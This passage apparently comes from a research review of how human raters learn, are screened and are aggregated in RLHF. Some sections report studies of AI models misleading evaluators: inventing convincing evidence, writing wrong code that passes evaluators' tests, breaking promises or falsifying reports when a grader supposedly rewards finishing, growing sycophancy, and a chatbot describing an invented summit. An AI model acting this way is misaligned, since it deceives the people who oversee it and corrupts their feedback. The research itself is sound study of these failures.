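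Summary scores can also do harm. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, students estimated how many of the last eight trials they had got right, and 12 of them then received a score that contradicted their estimate. Their accuracy on the harder trials fell from 97.9% to 77.1%, then rose to 91.7% after the scores stopped. The scores favoured neither "left" nor "right", so they may have shaken the students' trust in what they saw. An accurate rater with a poor agreement score might react the same way.

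Most of these effects faded within a session. However, the study that compared types of feedback found that false feedback after each trial also changed sensitivity, to the point where people might see a left shift as a right one. It also found that changes in sensitivity lasted overnight, unlike changes in criterion, so some of the damage may be harder to undo.

Preference raters might recover more slowly than these participants. The students who improved without feedback could still see the lines, which gave them a reason to return to their original answers. A rater who lacks the knowledge to check a medical claim has no such reason. But a rater who knows that a score measures only agreement can discount it, while the participants had no reason to suspect that "incorrect" was a lie.

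Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Bias in perceptual learning*, argue that people learn to perceive the distinctions their environment rewards, and that whether the result counts as biased depends on the standard and the setting. For example, someone who has learned to treat two speech sounds as the same has trouble telling them apart in a new language that distinguishes them, but improves with practice. By this account, a rater who gets better at predicting the majority has acquired a skill, which becomes a bias when the developer uses the labels as evidence of which response is better.

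Accurate feedback may reverse an error that raters learned, as it did for Herzog and Fahle's participants. But if the error came from selection, the people who would have given the right answers are gone. The company would have to teach the remaining raters something they never knew, or change its cut-off before hiring replacements.

### What people learn from a biased AI system

False feedback, which marks correct answers as wrong, is an extreme case. People can also pick up a bias from a source that only gives its own answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people view arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers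 did so 65% of the time.

Another 50 people then worked with this system. They first judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias. On each of the next 300, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and could change their mind. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50. Because they gave these answers before the AI's appeared, they were not just copying it.

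Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such change. This seems to be evidence against colleagues passing on a shared error, but it may not apply to consensus feedback, which combines many people's answers. Each answer the participants saw came from one person, and the group that supplied the answers said "sad" only 55% of the time. If each person independently had a 55% chance of calling an evenly balanced array sad, the majority in a group of 11 would do so about 63% of the time, which is close to the AI's 65%. People could therefore learn a bias more readily from majority verdicts than from any one colleague.

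Trust in the source matters too. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and 11% of the time when another person did. Glickman and Sharot also switched the labels. People who saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person became biased more slowly, reaching 55.3% "sad" by the end. Those who saw human answers labeled as an AI's reached 54.6%. Raters might give similar weight to an answer their employer presents as official, though the study did not test this.

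The same process can improve judgment. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. One algorithm always gave the true figure, and another gave figures about 25 points too high on average. After 30 trials with the accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. After 30 trials with the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. In a longer follow-up with another 50 people, participants' bias grew from block to block and averaged 5.0 points.

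People did not notice how much the biased algorithm had affected them. They said the accurate one had influenced them more, although both had affected them about equally. Asking raters whether a score or a colleague has swayed them is therefore unlikely to uncover the problem.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) offers some evidence that such a bias can persist after contact with its source ends. In three experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI on a task resembling medical diagnosis kept making its errors after its help ended, including on new items, and made more errors than people who had never had help. But the unaided phase was part of the same experiment, so the study does not show whether the bias would last for months.

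*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a follow-up to that study, reports that people in the original study could do the task well alone and that the AI's errors were easy to see. The follow-up found that warning people about AI errors reduced the bias they acquired. Telling raters that the majority is sometimes wrong might help too, but the effect would probably be weaker if their pay still depended on agreeing with the majority.

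### What happened when researchers filtered inconsistent raters

Companies could instead remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this kind of filter, which, unlike an agreement cut-off, does not compare a rater with the majority.

The researchers found plenty of inconsistency. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI responses, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because one researcher decided which requests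 were equivalent.

To measure inconsistency across PluriHarms, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random

A value near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of that person's scores. The researchers then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency was not just random error around the same average.

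Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The paper's simulations drew five raters per request and compared their majority verdict with that of the whole pool. The verdict changed for 17 requests when the raters came from the consistent half and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. Screening raters can evidently change what is learned from a dataset, even when nobody changes a rating.

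But the new verdicts were not necessarily better. The dataset has no independent standard of harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their measure may also penalize careful judgment. A rater who gives every request about weapons a 90 and every request about privacy a 20 would look more consistent than one who distinguishes a question about the history of a weapon from a request to build it. The more consistent half may therefore include people who judge by topic and ignore the details.

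Repeating the same item is a cleaner test of carelessness. Someone who chooses at random will contradict themselves on about half of the repeats. The always-right rater from the earlier example would pass, but so would the rater who always prefers length, because that rater makes the same error each time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks also cannot detect people who steadily apply a different meaning of a word such as "helpful". A repeat test can screen out careless raters without penalizing those who disagree with others, but it leaves a shared bias in place.

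### When agreement is a good guide

Consensus feedback costs far less than accurate feedback and gives a rater the same information when most raters are right about an item. But if most are wrong, a majority vote compounds the error, and a rater who follows it will usually learn the wrong answer.

Comparing raters with one another can reveal many rating problems. Someone who reads a five-point scale backwards will disagree with colleagues on almost every clear comparison, and a company can spot this within a few dozen items without establishing any right answers. A rater who rewards friendliness when the guidelines ask for accuracy will also stand out if the others have understood the guidelines. When a task is simple enough for nearly everyone to do correctly, as with the photographs that Hata and colleagues used, a majority vote is a reasonable standard.

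The harm from learning from consensus feedback depends mainly on whether the majority's mistakes have a pattern. If the majority is wrong on 10% of pairs for no particular reason, its feedback is noisy but gives raters no false rule to adopt. If the same 10% are all pairs in which the worse response sounds more confident, every mistaken correction favors the more confident response. Feedback can therefore do harm even when the majority's overall accuracy is high. In the example about length, the majority was right on 80% of pairs but wrong on every pair where raters most needed correcting.

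Selecting raters by their agreement with the majority can exclude accurate raters even when the majority's errors follow no pattern, because an accurate rater falls below the cut-off if the majority is wrong often enough. A lenient cut-off of 60% would still exclude someone who clicks at random or reads the scale backwards, and would keep the accurate rater in the example. A strict cut-off will reliably keep accurate raters only if the majority is almost always right.

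Strict screening may backfire when responses are written confidently, because it may exclude the best fact-checkers. If Hosking and colleagues marked the errors in their study correctly, someone who caught every error would disagree with typical crowdworkers on at least 22% of the assertive responses, and would fail a cut-off of 85% agreement. On cautious responses the disagreement could be as low as about 5%, so the same person could pass easily.

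## How a changing AI model affects what raters can learn

Practice prepares raters for later work only if the later responses resemble the ones they practiced on. In RLHF, this resemblance fades because training makes the kinds of responses raters reward more common, and raters then judge the new model's responses. Mistakes that raters usually catch become rare, so after a few rounds they may know a lot about mistakes the model no longer makes. Mistakes they usually miss can persist or spread.

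### Why the flaws that raters miss remain

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre describes adverse selection for responses that only look good. Raters penalize the misrepresentations they see through and reward the rest, so training may turn accidental misrepresentations into more sophisticated deception.

Suppose a model writes 200 flawed responses, 100 with an obvious flaw and 100 with a subtle one. A rater catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 30% of the subtle ones, for a total of 120, or 60%. Of the 80 flaws the rater misses, 70 are subtle, or 87.5%. If the next model's flaws have that mix, the same rater will catch only 37.5% of them, even though the rater's skill hasn't changed.

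The table continues the example for another round. The last column shows how much the rater gains from having learned earlier to catch 90% of obvious flaws instead of 80%.

| | Subtle flaws as a share of all flaws | Share of flaws the rater catches | Gain from the earlier improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 60% | 5 points |
| Second model | 87.5% | 37.5% | 1.3 points |
| Third model | 98% | 31.2% | 0.2 points |

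A rater's catch rate can fall even as the model improves. If training removes every flaw the rater catches and adds no new ones, the second model produces 80 flaws per 1,000 responses and the rater misses 50 of them, down from 80 missed with the first model. But if the second model still produces 200, perhaps because people now ask it harder questions or because training has replaced obvious flaws with subtle ones, the rater misses 125. In practice, training changes a model's general tendencies, so penalizing obvious flaws may also reduce subtle ones that have the same cause. If flaws become rarer, raters who receive accurate feedback may become slower to flag them, as people did in the experiments on rare categories.

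A model can mislead raters without understanding them or intending to fool them. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviews Emmons, who studies systems that learn by trial and error from people who see only part of what happens. Emmons and his colleagues proved that if such a system gets the best possible ratings but does not do what is best for the people, it must be engaging in deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation makes people overestimate how well things are going. Overjustification corrects people's doubts about the system's work but harms the work too much in the process.

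Emmons illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice the cleaning while they try to watch television is overjustification. Experience probably helps raters more with overjustification. A rater can learn to discount a response that keeps describing how carefully it was checked, because the description is visible. Rating more responses does not reveal the problems that a response hides.

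### Collecting labels once or continually

A developer could try to break the loop by collecting all the labels before training begins. Raters would then never see the trained model's responses, so the model could not exploit them directly. Tyre notes that this only moves the problem to the reward model, which the AI system can exploit as it would have exploited the raters. If the raters missed subtle flaws in the fixed set, their labels don't train the reward model to penalize those flaws. The reward model also has to score responses unlike any in its training data, where its own errors add to the raters'. Nobody looks at those responses, so even an obvious flaw can spread if the reward model scores it highly.

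Collecting new labels as the model changes can reduce overoptimization, which occurs when a model earns higher scores from the reward model without becoming better by the labeler's standard. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examined this over four rounds of labeling and training with a small language model. In each round, a simulated labeler compared the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model learned from the comparisons. Overoptimization tended to shrink over successive rounds, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from every round so far worked best.

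The simulated labeler was a larger reward model whose labels served as the ground truth. The results therefore show that fresh labels bring a reward model closer to the labeler, but not that they correct for the labeler's errors.

Data from Meta suggest how quickly old labels can lose their value. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, either in ready-made conversations or while chatting with the model themselves. Nie and colleagues then tested how well reward models predicted those choices:

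| Labels used to train the reward model | Batch it had to predict | Accuracy, ready-made conversations | Accuracy, live chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2024 | September | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Up to September 2024 | October | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| Up to September 2024 | November | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| Up to September 2024 | December | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| Up to December 2024 | December | 74.2% | 66.9% |

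Within a month, the September reward model's accuracy on live chats had fallen to about chance. Meta had kept its annotation guidelines largely the same, so a change in instructions is unlikely to explain the drop. But the annotators or the topics may have changed along with the chat model, and a person might carry lessons from one batch to the next better than a reward model does. The annotators were also judging how engaging a response was, so there was no right answer to learn.

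Developers disagree about whether to keep older labels. For the part of Llama 3 that handles images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports keeping only recent batches of human preferences and dropping batches whose responses differed too much from the current model's. Wolf and colleagues found it best to keep all labels, but their simulated labeler applied the same standard in every round. Nie and colleagues also kept their old labels and found that adding new ones barely affected accuracy on earlier batches.

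Continual labeling helps raters mainly by letting them practice on the responses they need to judge. However, each round also gives the model another chance to be rewarded for flaws the raters still miss.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models.

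The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the share of outputs that people approved. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

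| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds compared with 540). But the outputs had changed in ways that defeated their usual checks. The original question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained one argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors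 that evaluators looked for first.

The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) argues that much of this effect may come from faults in the setup. The critics inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as the judge, the critics estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

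The original study's first author told its critics that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either. The critics reply that those judges had other help that the reward models lacked.

They then repeated the version based on general preferences with a newer model that could reason step by step, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original study. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the original decline also depended on something else, perhaps the older model.

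The ICLR Blogposts critique reran only one of the original study's three versions and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. For programming, it points out that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but it did not rerun the training. The critique also does not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

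The original study is therefore a poor guide to how often well-run RLHF produces misleading models. Its measurements of people are still valid, because the evaluators saw the passages and accepted more wrong answers. They show that a change in the responses can sharply reduce raters' accuracy even when the raters' skill and effort stay the same.

The fault in the setup also suggests when to expect the problem. If a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model training it cannot check the answer, the model can learn little except how to sound convincing. A rater with no medical training and three minutes for a medical question is in much the same position as the reward model without the passage.

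### When a model acts on what it believes the grader wants

A model could also learn something more general than a set of tricks, namely to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches this. It is difficult to observe directly because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

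The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other's, the reverse was true. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

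| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the style the grader supposedly favored gained influence during training relative to the styles attributed to users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The balance among those three changed little. The increase was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

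The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to please human raters in the same way. If they do, raters would have more trouble learning from experience. A rater who sees 1,000 honest responses can't tell from them whether the model is honest or has learned that raters reward honesty. When raters learn to penalize one trick, a model that has learned to please them might avoid it only where it predicts they will check.

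### When raters' bias makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when training amplifies a preference for agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's responses that agree with it before training. After training, in the ideal case, the share is

p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

where A is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, C is the same average over correcting responses, r is a response's reward, and β is the strength of optimization (1/λ in the earlier formula). Sycophancy rises if A is larger than C and falls if it is smaller.

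With weak optimization, the result depends on whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the difference between the two average rewards equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. With strong optimization, the few highest-scoring responses largely determine the averages A and C, which can reverse the result.

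Suppose 20% of a model's responses agree with the false belief. Eight in ten of these are tactful, and raters choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The other two in ten are clumsy flattery, which raters choose only 2% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are about −0.45, so on average raters favor corrections. Weak optimization (β = 0.2) slightly lowers the share of agreeing responses, to 19.3%. At β = 1 the share rises to 23%. At β = 10, the strength used in the earlier example with λ = 0.1, it reaches 92%, because strong training eliminates the clumsy flattery and makes tactful agreement much more common.

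The next round of labeling starts from a different mix of responses. Almost all the agreeing responses are now tactful, so the average log-odds are 0.41, and even weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic. The raters' preferences have stayed the same, but training has removed the responses that nearly everyone rejected, and with them the labels that counted most heavily against agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not study repeated rounds, so this is an extrapolation from their formula.

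Whether training amplifies a model's agreement with false beliefs depends on how the model behaved beforehand as well as on the raters. If the model almost never agreed with false beliefs, training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters' bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If so, having raters chat with the latest model would keep their experience up to date but could also make their labels more biased.

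### Whether raters can keep up

The examples so far assume that raters learn nothing about the new model, but they may well learn to catch more of its flaws. In the first example, suppose the rater studies the second model's subtle flaws and goes from catching 30% of them to catching 50%. The rater now catches 55% of all the second model's flaws, up from 37.5% but still below the 60% achieved with the first model. A company that compared only the overall rates for the two models would conclude that the rater had got worse. The rater would have to catch about 56% of subtle flaws to match the original rate.

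Companies can also change what they ask of raters. In Meta's project, emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but the one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%, and people used the product slightly less. Nie and colleagues adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer emojis. They also found that a reward model scored English replies higher when people wrote in Hindi, and collected extra preference pairs to correct it. These pairs and new training examples cut the share of replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases.

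These corrections worked because the faults were easy to measure. Software can count emojis and detect the language of a reply, so Meta did not have to rely on raters to notice the problem. Such simple checks cannot detect an invented statistic in an otherwise sound answer. If raters also miss it, the people who write the guidelines may not know they need to address it.

People who use AI often might be better at spotting its faults, since they sometimes find out that a response was wrong. The Czech readers who received feedback learned to recognize AI-written text, but recognizing a style is different from knowing whether a claim is true. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers weak evidence that familiarity is not enough. Three academics who study generative AI judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more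 on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance.

Some questions in the last round were about things that did not exist. One chatbot, asked about an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, described the summit's outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. Someone who checked only whether the sources were real would have found nothing wrong.

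The study had three evaluators and no comparison group of people who rarely use AI, so it cannot show whether frequent use helps. The tasks and evaluation forms also changed between rounds, so fatigue, harder questions or the new forms could each explain why the evaluators' judgments changed.

As with other kinds of experience, frequent use of AI probably helps most with faults that users soon discover, such as code that crashes or a suggested train that doesn't exist. Even then, what users learn can go out of date. Someone who learned to distrust an older model because it contradicted itself may trust a newer one that argues consistently for a wrong answer.

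## Why agreement between raters cannot reveal an error they share

Statisticians have many methods for finding careless, harsh or unreliable raters by comparing raters with one another. These comparisons show only how raters differ, so a company cannot use them to detect a mistake that nearly all its raters make unless it adds information or assumptions from outside the labels.

### Two explanations for the same labels

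Suppose three raters compare 200 pairs of responses. One response in each pair has more confident wording, and each rater independently chooses it 90% of the time. The labels would look roughly like this:

| Raters who chose the confident response | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 146 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 |

The table would be the same whether the confident response is better in every pair or worse in every pair. In the first case, each rater is right 90% of the time and the majority is right on 195 pairs, while in the second those figures fall to 10% and five pairs. If raters respond only to the wording, the table also fits every case in between.

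Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that two or more explanations predict the same data. Collecting more labels doesn't solve it, because any statistic calculated from them has the same value whether the raters are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, examined AI models' judgments on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons with known answers. Later judgments supported a model's first choice 68.8% of the time when that choice was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so a second opinion gave almost no evidence about whether the first was correct.

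Asking people how sure they are does not solve the problem either. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) show this with two invented yes-or-no questions. On both, two-thirds of people answer "yes" and are 67% sure, while one-third answer "no" and are 83% sure. Everyone reasons perfectly from what they know, but the right answer is "no" to one question and "yes" to the other. The questions differ only in how people would have voted if the truth had been the opposite, and this cannot be worked out from their actual votes and confidence.

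### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. In the example above, two raters both choose the confident response on 81% of pairs and both reject it on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the confident response comes first in half of the pairs, each rater chooses "Response 1" half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and with observed agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. Many researchers would call that substantial agreement, but kappa is 0.64 whether the raters are right 90% of the time or 10%.

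Kappa also depends on how the company records the choices. If it recorded them as "confident" and "plain" instead of "Response 1" and "Response 2", chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be zero. A kappa of zero would show that the raters agreed only because they all followed the wording, but not whether the wording was a good guide to quality.

Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar idea but can handle numerical scores and any number of raters. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Pearson correlation measures only whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. If one rater scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is a perfect 1. But they never give the same score to the same response, and alpha for numerical scores is 0.

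Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own data. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The correlations between pairs of raters were 0.17 or 0.18, which the researchers had first reported as low but positive agreement. But Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.014, almost zero. The raters used the five-point scale very differently, with average ratings of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and correlation is not affected by such differences. One pair had a correlation of 0.166 but an alpha of −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

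The ranking of the AI models was therefore unstable, and removing one annotator changed the winner in two of three cases. The average number of emojis a model used explained 78.7% of the differences between models' average ratings, but one annotator's ranking closely followed emoji count and another's had a slight negative correlation with it.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators, and that three could not produce one no matter how many sentences they rated. Reliable here means that another panel would probably produce a similar ranking. So if most people give higher ratings to longer strings of emojis, 27 annotators could reliably rank the models by emoji count.

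### How the Dawid–Skene method estimates raters' errors

The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, goes further than an agreement score. It estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together, using only the labels. Suppose raters check responses for factual errors. The method works as follows:

1. Guess which responses are faulty, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate how often each rater flags faulty responses and passes sound ones.
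3. Recalculate the probability that each response is faulty, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If a rater is right with probability p on both faulty and sound responses, their vote gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). That weight is 2.94 for a rater who is right 95% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time. If the 95% rater flags a response and two 70% raters pass it, the total is 2.94 − 0.85 − 0.85, or about 1.25 in favor of the response being faulty. When half of all responses are faulty, the chance that this one is faulty is 78%, so the weighted vote goes against the majority.

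These weights are correct only if raters' errors are independent given the truth. This means that if we know a response is faulty, learning that one rater missed the error must not make it more likely that another rater missed it too. When confident wording misleads several raters at once, their errors are not independent.

Imagine five raters who check 1,000 responses. Three of them trust confident wording, two are careful, and none makes any other mistakes:

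| Type of response | Number | Three trusting raters | Two careful raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, plainly worded | 300 | Flag | Flag |
| Faulty, confidently worded | 100 | Pass | Flag |
| Sound | 600 | Pass | Pass |

The majority vote marks 300 responses as faulty and 700 as sound. The trusting raters match all of these labels, while the two careful raters appear to raise false alarms on 100 of the 700 "sound" responses, or 14%. The method then gives the trusting raters all the weight, and the next round changes nothing, so it ranks the two careful raters last even though they are the most accurate.

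If raters are assumed to err independently, two raters are more likely to make the same 100 mistakes than three are. The wrong explanation, in which the two careful raters are mistaken, therefore fits the labels better than the correct one, and a better first guess would not change that. The same reasoning would have led to the right answer if the careful raters had been in the majority.

Dependence between raters can make the calculation wrong even when it starts with the correct error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three AI judges, in which the first and third usually vote alike. The first votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". A calculation that assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, but the correct figure is 3.8%, because this combination of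 votes almost never occurs when the answer is "yes". The example is extreme, since the first and third judges are wrong more often than right.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not help. In one of their models, each judge is right more often than wrong, but on a fixed share of items the whole group tends towards the wrong answer. A method that assumes judges err independently gets those items wrong however many judges vote.

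The Dawid–Skene method has a mixed record with AI judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with majority voting on six datasets. Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5% on judgments of summaries, but lowered it from 70.1% to 55.1% on one set of comparisons between AI responses.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

When raters give scores instead of choosing between two answers, some are harsher than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing agencies use for exam marking, estimates this harshness and adjusts for it. The model describes how likely a rater is to give a score of k, such as 5, instead of the score just below it:

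ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of doing well on the criterion (such as accuracy or coherence), and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τ_k measures how reluctant the rater is to move from one score to the next, which helps identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τ_k are 0. A rater with a severity of 0 is then 2.7 times as likely to give the higher of the two scores as the lower one, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either. Under the model, a 5 from the harsher rater is therefore evidence of higher quality than a 5 from the other. Estimating severity requires raters' work to overlap, because otherwise a harsh rater can't be distinguished from one who happened to receive poor responses.

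The model cannot detect severity that all raters share. Adding 1 to every rater's severity and 1 to every response's quality leaves θ − ρ, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Analysts often choose between these solutions by setting the average severity to zero, but this is only a convention. To find out whether the whole pool is too harsh, they need scores from someone known to apply the right standard.

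Shared severity lowers every score and so leaves the ranking of responses intact, but a shared bias towards some responses can change it. If every rater gives long summaries extra credit, the model has no term for that credit and adds it to the summaries' estimated quality. Since the raters are equally severe, none of them would appear to be in error.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. They had scored news summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers, on a seven-point scale. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily was only 0.50. Most raters gave very high scores, so they would often have agreed by chance.

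T5 was the best AI model in the raw averages, but after the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it and above the summaries written by people. One rater stood out as both severe and inclined to use the middle of the scale.

The new ranking is tentative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source because they could not estimate a version that included all the sources. Each fit needs its own zero point, which makes comparisons between sources less secure, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept. The work shows that differences between raters can affect which AI model seems best, but it cannot show whether all 15 raters overvalued some feature of the summaries.

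### Methods that include shared error in the calculation

Some newer methods drop the independence assumption. CARE, from Zhao and colleagues, looks for hidden factors that make many judges' scores rise and fall together. It treats one factor as quality and the others as distortions, such as a preference for length, and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality factor.

By default, CARE treats the strongest factor as quality, because quality should affect nearly every judge, while distortions are usually weaker or affect only some. This rule would fail if a shared bias were strong enough. If confident wording influenced judges more than accuracy did, for example, CARE could treat confidence as quality and accuracy as the distortion. Where this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor.

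The researchers tested CARE on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 AI models as judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, it had the lowest error of any method tested, up to 26.8% lower than majority voting. They also used an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had added emojis or decorative formatting to responses. CARE's combined scores for the altered and original responses differed by an average of 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.51 for a simple average of the judges. Results on the other six datasets were more mixed. On one of them, one version of CARE scored 69.5%, majority voting scored 62.6%, and the other version of CARE scored 54.3%.

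Balasubramanian and colleagues instead estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote alike. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighboring atoms in a magnet line up. In its most flexible form, this tendency can differ between items whose true answer is "yes" and items whose true answer is "no". They tested it with six AI judges:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote that assumes independence | Most flexible Ising model |
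|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

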